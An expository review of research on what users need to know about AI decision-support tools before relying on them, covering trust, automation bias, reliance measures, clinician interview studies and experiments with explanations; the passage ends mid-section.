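# What people need to know about an AI system before they rely on it

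## The decision a user faces, and two kinds of explanation

AI systems now advise people on decisions that people still make themselves. A radiologist reads scans with software that marks suspicious areas, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, and a patient asks a chatbot about a symptom. None of these systems is always right, so users must decide whether to follow each piece of advice, check it or ignore it. Research on informing users concerns what they need to know about a system to make that decision well. Much of its vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which covered autopilots and alarms long before AI.

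A radiologist near the end of a shift opens a chest scan on which the software reports no suspicious lesion. The radiologist can follow the suggestion and sign the report, check it by searching the lungs again, which takes minutes that other patients need, or ignore it and lose whatever the software gets right. A confident but wrong prediction looks the same on the screen as a correct one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how a usually reliable system can confidently predict a low risk of cancer from an image unlike those it learned from, leading a busy clinician to stop considering alternatives.

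### Explaining the model and explaining the system

The model is only one part of the system the radiologist uses. It is the trained mathematical function that turns the pixels of a scan into a score. The system is the model and everything around it, including the scanner that supplies the image, the threshold above which a score becomes a mark on the screen, the display, and the hospital's rules about who looks at it and when. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) points out that machine-learning systems have dependencies and maintenance problems that go beyond the trained model. If a hospital raises the threshold to cut false alarms, the tool will miss more cancers, even though the model hasn't changed.

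A model-level explanation describes how a model produces its outputs, either in general or for one output. For the lung tool, it might be a coloured map laid over the scan, showing which pixels most influenced the score. A user-level explanation describes what a system is for, how well it works, where it fails and how to act on its output. For the same tool, it might be a statement that the software misses small lesions on images from older scanners, so the radiologist should search those images unaided.

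The map can give the radiologist good reason to doubt the score, for example if the influential pixels lie outside the lung. But the map describes a computation, and the radiologist must still work out whether the result is correct. The statement about older scanners is directly relevant to what the radiologist should do with the next scan, even though it doesn't describe the computation.

Lee and See made this division before today's AI tools, in *Trust in automation* (2004). They sorted what people can know about an automated system into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms operate) and purpose (why its designers built it). Process information belongs in a model-level explanation, and the other two belong in a user-level one. They recommended that designers give operators all three and show how past performance depends on the situation. *Improving Human-AI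 Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) takes up this second idea as "behavior descriptions", which are details of how an AI performs on subgroups of cases.

People confuse the two kinds of explanation partly because the word "transparency" covers both. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) lists data provenance, interpretability, communication of uncertainty and disclosure of limitations among its meanings. Of the 29 people who answered the paper's questionnaire at a Geneva hospital, 13 had never encountered the idea of AI transparency, though 25 rated it important or very important. A hospital that asks a vendor for transparency may well get pixel maps but no information about scanners.

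One kind of explanation can also be present without the other. Hill argues, on theoretical grounds, that an opaque source can support a well-grounded decision if evidence of its validity and limits is still usable when someone decides. He also argues that a decision based on an explainable system can be poorly grounded if the caveats are lost before they reach the user. An account of how a system works may not help users tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with no evidence that it did.

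People get user-level explanations in several ways. A model card is a short structured document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Onboarding gives people instruction and practice before or during their first use of a particular system. AI-literacy training teaches how AI tools in general work and fail, without covering the measured failures of any one system.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

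Whatever people read or hear about a system, they act on their mental model of it, which is their beliefs about what it can do and when it errs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as a function that labels each input "true" or "false" according to whether the AI's output for it is correct. It defines the user's mental model as another such function, over the features the user can see. The two can differ because users may have information the AI lacks, as when a doctor knows whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine but the health record doesn't show it. They can also differ because people learn from few cases and forget some of them.

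In their experiments, online workers decided whether to accept the verdicts of an AI called Marvin on objects passing along an assembly line. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. One worker faced a version in which Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before learning to overrule it on those too. After another mistake on a red one, the worker realised that colour did not matter. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds. A sentence at the start about Marvin's failures on small circles could have prevented these mistakes. Clinicians who learn a tool's failures by trial and error make their mistakes while treating patients.

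Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it looks like the best option. A questionnaire can therefore show that users report high trust, but not whether they followed the right advice.

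In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two failures of reliance. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

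Researchers now classify reliance on AI advice case by case. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, *A Framework of Automation Use*, 2001). *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes two kinds of mistake that result: people act on a wrong instruction (a commission error) or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both in an experiment. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software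 failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without software.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

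The same people may rely on a machine too much in one setting and too little in another. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs shown for three-quarters of a second. When students saw the machine's verdict before answering, they erred more often by following a wrong verdict than by rejecting a right one. In a separate set of experiments, students answered first, saw the verdict afterwards, and then chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the machine's. Of those who had learned that the machine was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the second result suggests that a good accuracy figure may not be enough to persuade people to use a good tool.

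### Why overall accuracy is not enough

The accuracy figure can lead people to the wrong policy even when they take it seriously. Imagine 100 cases, 60 of a common kind and 40 unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the common cases and 55% of the unusual ones, which makes 57 + 22 = 79 right answers. The person is right 75% of the time on both kinds.

A user who knows only the totals compares 79 with 75, concludes that the AI is better, and gets 79 right answers by always following it. A user who knows where the AI is weak can follow it on the common cases and decide alone on the unusual ones, which gives 57 + 30 = 87. To do this, the user needs the AI's separate accuracy rates for common and unusual cases, which the 79% total doesn't show, and a way to recognise an unusual case on sight. The user loses an average of 0.2 right answers (75% less 55%) for each unusual case mistaken for a common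 one, so a user who spots only half of the unusual cases gets 83. A warning about older scanners is therefore more useful than one about "atypical images", because a radiologist can identify an older scanner.

The gain depends on the errors having a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If the AI's 21 errors had fallen at random across the 100 cases, the best policy would have been to always follow it, and no account of its weak spots could have helped the user get more than 79 right. Real systems do tend to have weak spots. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning strong on some difficult tasks and poor on some simpler ones.

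The example also shows that "appropriate" is ambiguous. On the 60 common cases, the user with the better policy accepts three wrong answers from the AI. Judged case by case, that is overreliance. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) allow a looser standard, under which people rely appropriately if they rely on the system in situations where it is more accurate than they are. The user meets that standard, and it is fairer to someone who cannot know which three answers will be wrong.

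### Two measures of reliance

To score reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone, so in most experiments they record the person's first answer before showing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios, using only cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is correct.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

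Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates underreliance, and a low RSR overreliance.

With 400 cases in the example above, 240 common and 160 unusual, the counts are whole numbers. We assume that within each kind of case the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The person's first answer is wrong in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 79 of these. The person's first answer is right in the other 300, and the AI is wrong in 63 of these. In the remaining 258 cases, both are right (237) or both are wrong (21), and the person keeps the shared answer.

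| What the user does | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 79/79 = 100% | 0/63 = 0% | 316 (79%) |
| Never follows the AI | 0/79 = 0% | 63/63 = 100% | 300 (75%) |
| Follows it on common cases only | 57/79 = 72% | 54/63 = 86% | 348 (87%) |
| Follows it now and then, with little insight | 40/79 = 51% | 39/63 = 62% | 316 (79%) |

A user who accepts all of the AI's advice gets a perfect RAIR and one who accepts none of it gets a perfect RSR, so neither measure alone shows whether a user is exercising judgement. Final accuracy can be the same for users who need different kinds of help. The users in the first and last rows both finish with 316, though the first needs a reason to resist the AI and the last needs help telling its good advice from its bad. Accuracy is still the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews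 22 studies, of which 16 measured accuracy, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw only which features had mattered, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. Either result alone would have been misleading about whether the examples helped.

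In practice, nobody can score 100% on both, because nobody can detect random errors. Even the sensible policy in the table scores 72% and 86%, and actual users can do much worse. When Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, those who received advice without explanations had an RSR of about 72% but a RAIR of only about 30%, which means they rejected more than two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them.

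Neither ratio covers cases in which the person and the AI agree. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because, when all three answers match, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. This omission matters in medicine, where a radiologist may overlook a lesion, see that the software found nothing either, and sign the report. That is a serious mistake, reinforced by the software's result, but it lowers neither ratio. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ignores the first answer and counts the case as overreliance.

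## Finding out what users want to know

To warn users about the kinds of case a tool handles badly, developers need to know which kinds users can recognise and which they find difficult. Developers usually measure accuracy on the categories in their data, which may differ from these. So far, researchers have studied what users need mostly by interviewing small groups of clinicians.

### Interviews, sample documents and workshops

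Before people try a tool, researchers can interview them about how they work now and what they expect. During use, researchers can record the questions people ask when an output puzzles them, which they may forget an hour later. Afterwards, researchers can ask what people wish they had known at the start. In a think-aloud session, users voice their thoughts as they work. Alvarado, of the University of Bradford, reports one in which 12 pathologists from seven UK hospitals completed a skin-cancer report with an AI tool and then gave a brief interview. The session assessed how easy and acceptable the tool was to use, but researchers could use the same set-up to collect questions about when to believe it.

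People who have never received documentation for an AI tool may find it hard to say what it should contain, so some researchers show them samples. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and showed them three documents about one model. From the start, the clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from. Their requests became more specific when they saw a sample with a section on class imbalance, meaning how unevenly the data covers different groups. One clinician then asked whether a model would suit a patient with stage N2 cancer if all the patients in its data were N1. Showing samples can also bias the results. Everyone in this study saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected which one they preferred.

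Workshops put people with different jobs at one table, where they have to defend their priorities to each other.

With any of these methods, it is easy to ask the wrong people. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people involved with hospital AI in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. A company director told them that invitations to discuss AI often bring a head physician or a researcher, who has time to attend, but the company also wants to hear from people who would use the tool daily, such as emergency-room staff. Some hospitals kept clinicians out of early development to protect their time, and interviewees partly blamed this for products that did not meet everyday needs. Of the 26 clinicians Mingels and colleagues invited to an interview, 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. Those eight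 might well have wanted shorter documents than the clinicians who agreed.

### What pathologists asked about a prostate-cancer assistant

Much of the later work builds on a laboratory study of an AI assistant for grading prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the severity of a cancer by looking at slices of tissue, and they often disagree. In *Hello AI* (2019), Winter, Wilcox, Carrie Cai and others at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions. The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons behind each prediction, including general facts about the assistant before they started. They compared these facts with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek: which standards the colleague applies and how well those fit with their own.

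A follow-up paper, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), describes these requests in more detail. Pathologists asked about the assistant's strengths and limits, both overall and on the kinds of tissue they find hard. They asked what information it used, for example whether it had access to the patient's history. They also asked about its design objective, meaning what the developers had optimised it for. The developers might have wanted it to miss few cancers or to raise few false alarms, and might have designed it to work alone or to make up for common human errors.

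The most unusual request was to know the assistant's "point of view". A network learns to grade from examples that particular pathologists have labelled, so it tends to take on their standards. If they graded severely, it probably will too. A pathologist who knows this can allow for it when the assistant suggests a surprisingly high grade.

The team could not answer some of these questions at first. Pathologists wanted to know how the model handled difficult cases such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled those cases, so the team could not calculate the model's accuracy on them. Labelling takes a lot of experts' time, so the team did it only when the model's performance stopped improving and they needed to find out where it went wrong.

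Precision and recall, two standard measures of accuracy, were of little use to pathologists who did not know how often they erred on each kind of case. A pathologist inclined to call a cancer grade group 2 wanted to know how likely that grade was to be too high, and how likely the model was to make the same mistake. The team found that the model was much better than general pathologists at telling grade group 1 from the more severe group 2. They therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully when it suggested group 1.

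The way the team worded its questions to engineers also mattered. When the team asked what inputs another model took, an engineer answered "images and metadata". The same engineer mentioned how the disease had progressed over time when asked what doctors would normally consider that the model did not receive.

The pathologists' answers also led the team to change the assistant. The pathologists minded missed tumours far more than false alarms, because they would review whatever the assistant marked but might never notice what it missed. So the team tuned the model to miss fewer patches of tumour. If the team had asked what users wanted to know only after finishing the model, it could have described this weakness but not reduced it.

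### What other clinicians asked for

Mingels and colleagues sort their interviewees' requests into four needs. The first is to know the training population, so that a clinician can judge whether a patient resembles the people in the data. Clinicians wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had left out. One clinician gave the hypothetical example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, and said that users forget such exclusions in practice.

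Second, clinicians need performance figures that are useful in clinical practice. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single number for how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if it has the wrong balance of missed cases and false alarms for the clinical question. Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment on.

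The third is for clear limits of use. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Some people used it to choose the first treatment instead, and got inadequate recommendations. The AI experts said that developers often describe limitations too vaguely, and that those without a clinical background struggle to judge which ones matter. They thought it safest for the software to block predictions outside its scope. Clinicians were divided on this. One objected that some patients in their sixties function like people over 70, so a clinician should decide whether an age limit applies.

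Fourth, interviewees wanted the information inside the software they already use, without developers' jargon, and with a short summary first and more detail on request. They had mixed feelings about pop-up warnings, which busy clinicians may dismiss without reading.

None of the three sample documents met all four needs. Interviewees' least favourite was the model card, a format intended mainly for developers. They preferred the first page of Model Facts, a sheet for clinicians that borrows from the boxes used to summarise a drug's benefits and risks. But it left out the size of the training data, the class imbalance and the criteria for including patients. TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journal articles, covered more of this, though clinicians found parts of it too technical. One clinician would have used TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts when applying the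 model in the clinic.

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) found similar trouble with performance figures. For *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, they interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about an AI that judges how well stroke patients perform their exercises. After a tutorial, they asked what score the AI would need before participants would use it. Most found this hard to answer. Many of those who named a figure chose one between 80% and 90%. One participant thought 70–80% might be enough if a therapist made the final assessment, but wanted at least 95% if the AI worked alone.

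The AI scored between 77% and 82%. According to the tutorial, a second therapist matched the first about as well as the AI did. A clinic that insisted on 90% would turn down a tool that performs about as well as a colleague. Participants found this comparison useful and asked for more like it. They also wanted to know how much time the AI would save, whether therapists make better decisions with it than without it, and how well it handles borderline cases. Several asked for a trial period, because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them.

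Participants understood the general idea of the system after the tutorial, but only three of the 16 correctly predicted all three of its outputs for a new case. A short prediction task like this can reveal gaps in understanding that people don't mention in an interview.

### The Geneva workshops

Bjelogrlic and colleagues brought patients into the discussion. Their panel of 31 at the Geneva hospital included 11 health professionals, four software developers, three medical students and six people who represented patients, caregivers or parents. The method consists of six one-hour workshops, each of which uses the results of earlier ones:

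1. Before any briefing, members write down what they like and dislike about AI and what transparency should include.
2. Each member sorts cards, which name kinds of information or safeguard, into "essential", "useful" and "accessory".
3. Members rate how much transparency they would need on each item before accepting AI in five uses, from a public chatbot to treatment recommendations.
4. They hear a briefing of up to 20 minutes on ways to explain a model, then repeat the ratings.
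5. Lawyers answer the legal questions that have come up.
6. Small groups vote on concrete proposals, such as a notice about how the hospital handles data.

The card sort and the ratings produced different priorities. In the card sort, 84% of members called human review of automated decisions essential, but only 32% said the same of concrete examples and limits, which tied for 13th place among 18 items. In the ratings after the briefing, examples and limits came sixth, averaging 8.07 out of 10, compared with 8.24 for human review. Members' ratings varied widely, so small differences between items mean little. Even so, a hospital that ran only the card sort might have given low priority to information that the prostate pathologists and the Dutch clinicians both asked for.

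The choice of cards mattered too. The team drew them from three existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. The cards they kept did not cover data confidentiality or patient consent. Members kept raising both, but the team did not add them until the sixth workshop.

Members required more transparency when the stakes were higher, with average ratings rising from 6.5 for the public chatbot to 7.7 for treatment recommendations. The technical briefing made almost no difference. Average ratings for each use rose by at most 0.25 points, while individual answers typically varied by 2 to 4. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that members wanted more transparency as their technical understanding grew.

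Bjelogrlic and colleagues found that one hospital could complete the workshops and get usable results. Members accepted 79 of 151 proposed solutions without changes. The team proposes that other hospitals can do the same, but has not tested this. It also proposes to build the accepted solutions into working tools and measure whether people then rely on those tools appropriately, which nobody has yet done.

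### Do users need to know how the model reaches its answers?

For *Bridging perspectives*, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts in Finland and heard conflicting views on how well clinicians need to understand an AI tool. The AI experts repeatedly stressed that clinicians need to know a tool's scope of use but not the model's underlying logic. One said that clinicians care whether a tool has value and clinical evidence behind it, not whether they can interpret it. All four doctors thought it important to understand how an AI reaches specific decisions, though not the full technical details. One said, "If we cannot follow the logic, we cannot let it make the decision." Another wanted to see which parameters had affected a classification.

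The two professions' views overlapped. Several of the AI experts also thought that clinicians need to see how a system reaches its decisions, and three of the doctors stressed scope of use.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "logic", which can refer to how the model works in general or to why it gave a particular answer. Only 24% of the Geneva panel called an account of how the model works in general essential, but 68% said so of the factors that determined a decision. The Finnish doctors also asked about specific decisions. An AI expert may therefore be right that doctors needn't understand neural networks, but the doctors may still want reasons for a specific result.

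It is harder to say whether those reasons would help. Clinical evidence can show that a tool works well across many patients, but the doctor has to decide about one patient and is responsible for the outcome. Reasons might help the doctor notice when the tool is wrong about that patient, but only if the doctor knows how to use them. Lee and colleagues showed participants explanations of what would have to change in a patient's movement for the AI to reverse its verdict. Some understood the idea but could not see how to use it to check whether the verdict was right.

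The Finnish interviews cannot settle the matter. Three of the four doctors replied by email, and the interviewer asked no follow-up questions, so nobody asked the doctors what they would do with the reasons if they had them.

### Questions to start from

These studies show what people ask for, but not that answering the requests improves decisions. The closest evidence is a comparison among pathologists who used the prostate assistant after receiving the team's training materials. Of the 17 who gave feedback, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2. With the assistant, those nine had an average accuracy of 78%, against 72% for the other eight. Without it, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, which is not a significant difference. But Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and every pathologist had received the advice, so those who remembered it may have been paying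 more attention.

People may also ask for information that doesn't help them, or fail to ask for information that would. Mingels and colleagues suspect that many of the clinicians in their study knew too little about AI to express their needs fully. The questions below are a starting point, and whoever answers them still has to test whether the answers help users.

A clinician at the bedside might ask:

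- Is this tool meant for my patient and for this decision?
- What would I normally consider that it does not take in?
- On which kinds of case is it more accurate than I am, and on which is it less accurate?
- What mistakes does it make that no colleague would, such as marking half of a single gland as cancer?
- Whose judgement did it learn from, and does it tend to grade high or low?
- Did its developers care more about avoiding missed cases or false alarms?
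- What should I do when it disagrees with me?
- How confident is it in this result, and what factors led to it?

A department head has to decide whether to buy the tool and keep it. Goerss and colleagues found that clinicians who lead the adoption of AI focus on the quality and safety of care, while managers put more weight on efficiency and cost. A department head may have to answer for both:

- Do our staff make better decisions with the tool than without it?
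- Has anyone tested it on our own patients' data?
- How much time will it save once we count the time spent checking false alarms?
- What will it cost, and will it work with our existing systems?
- Who will train the staff, the vendor or the hospital?
- Who is responsible if someone uses it outside its scope?
- Who will keep checking it after the trial period?

The patient's questions have the least evidence behind them. Of these studies, only the Geneva workshops included patients, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues do not report their answers separately. The panel's priorities suggest these:

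- Are you using AI in my care, and what for?
- Can I ask a person to review its decision?
- Whom can I talk to about it?
- Where does the chatbot's answer come from?
- Who can see my data?
- Can I say no?

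## Deciding how much of the model's workings to explain

The Finnish doctors wanted reasons for specific decisions. For more than a decade, researchers have given people such reasons in experiments and measured how people used them. The results are mixed and depend largely on what the user can do with the explanation.

### What each kind of explanation shows

If a model is small, its developers can show all of it. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used one that predicted the prices of New York flats, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Anyone who sees these weights can work out roughly what the model will predict for another flat. A careful reader can also see where it will go wrong. For example,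 it prices a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 above the same flat with one, though few buyers would pay that much for the extra two.

Simple types of model become harder to understand as they grow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that neither linear models nor decision trees, which are branching series of simple tests, are understandable by nature. A large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

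For larger models, developers often show feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction. On an image, such as a lung scan, the scores form a heat map, and in a text they appear as highlighted words. The scores don't show whether an input should have mattered, so to spot an error, users must know enough about the task to judge that for themselves, as Chen, Liao and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023).

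Example-based explanations show cases from the training data that resemble the current one, often with the model's prediction and the right answer for each. These can show the user how well the model did on similar cases. If it got them wrong, the user has a reason to doubt the new output.

A language model can write out its reasoning along with its answer. This text seems to explain why the model gave that answer, but it may not describe the model's computation at all. A user can still check some of its claims, such as a laboratory value or a step of arithmetic.

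Researchers also look inside neural networks for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They might find, for example, that a pattern linked to hospital beds was active when a chest-scan model predicted pneumonia. A developer could see from this that the model may have learned the wrong thing, but a clinician would still need to know how often the prediction is wrong when the pattern is active. None of the experiments below gave users findings like this, so they cannot show whether such findings would help.

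### Visible weights and a flat with three bathrooms

In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the prices of flats. One group worked without a model. The other four saw the same predictions for almost every flat, but the researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

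People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights. The model was more accurate than they were on ordinary flats, so most participants would have done better by copying it.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who could not, even though one of those weights caused the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

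The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the flat itself. Two more experiments fit this explanation. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned there would be a model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. In the other, some of the 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one. People who saw the message also moved further from the model's inflated price.

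The red message told people to look twice at the case, without explaining how the model worked. It was a small user-level explanation, and it helped them more than seeing the model's weights did. But the experimenters knew in advance which flats were odd. A system in real use would have to detect such cases itself, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training another model to do so.

The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and experts might have made better use of the weights. The researchers did, choosing flats with surplus bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overprice them.

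### Explanations compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies that had reported gains from explanations and found that the AI alone had done better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In that situation, anything that persuades people to defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI any better.

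The team chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to separate persuasion from understanding. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law-school admission test. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, and sometimes words that supported the opposite answer. For the law-school questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

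On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88%, which is not significantly different from 89%. The other tasks followed the same pattern, and explanations prepared by a human did no better than automatic ones.

The overall scores hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. That looks like a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, although the team did not record people's first answers and so could not calculate either measure. On the book reviews, however, the explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on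 these reviews, and the team thinks they may have learned to discount its advice.

The team also tried showing arguments for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain answers less often, as the team had hoped. But people who suspected that the AI was wrong still had to find the right answer, and final accuracy did not improve.

The explanations had to be very informative to help users more than the confidence score already did. The team had adjusted the scores on the review tasks to improve their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Users can read how likely an output is to be wrong directly from a calibrated score, but not from highlighted words.

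### Heat maps and a biased model

Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied a similar question with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the team used a model it had deliberately trained to be biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

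Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas the model had used. The biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant these maps to look obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The figures below add the reported changes to that baseline.

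| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| AI's answer and heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The two groups who saw a biased model differed by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped a little. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3 points clinicians lost by seeing the biased answers.

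Most of the damage came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. To avoid this with a heat map, a clinician has to see that the highlighted area is bone, realise that bone density is irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the score is unfounded, and ignore it. Telling clinicians in one sentence that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over would have replaced most of those steps. The study did not test such a sentence, so its advantage is a guess, though the red message about bathrooms supports it.

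The study was a web survey, and clinicians with a real patient might look more carefully. Other research on medical images gives little reason to expect a large difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

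The meaning of a positive result depends on which cases the researchers included. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice. A study like that can show that explanations overcome underreliance but not whether they help people catch errors.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

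*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. This would explain why they accept an answer even when the evidence against it is on the screen. It differs from the common view that people are mentally lazy or that any explanation inspires trust.

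Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and catching a mistake is worth ten minutes of work to the user. If checking always reveals any mistake, each check is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes. A user who can check only by redoing the task, which takes five minutes, is better off accepting the answer. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if it cuts the check to one minute, but not if it takes five minutes to work through, however accurate it is.

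The researchers think that many earlier experiments used explanations of this last kind. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, following an explanation of the answer can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. With easy mazes, people overrelied just as much with an explanation as with only the AI's answer, which matches the older result. With harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, explanations reduced overreliance, and easier explanations reduced it more. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on those for harder mazes.

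This is good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice, and that a well-designed explanation can change it. But mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone who traces a proposed route can see whether it runs into a wall. Studying a heat map, however closely, won't prove that a patient has pneumonia. Vasconcelos and colleagues show what happens when an explanation makes checking easy, and it is up to developers to find out whether their own explanations do that.

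### Similar cases with known answers

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI's help to predict people's incomes from a table of facts or to classify biographies. The researchers compared feature attributions with an example-based explanation, which showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each.

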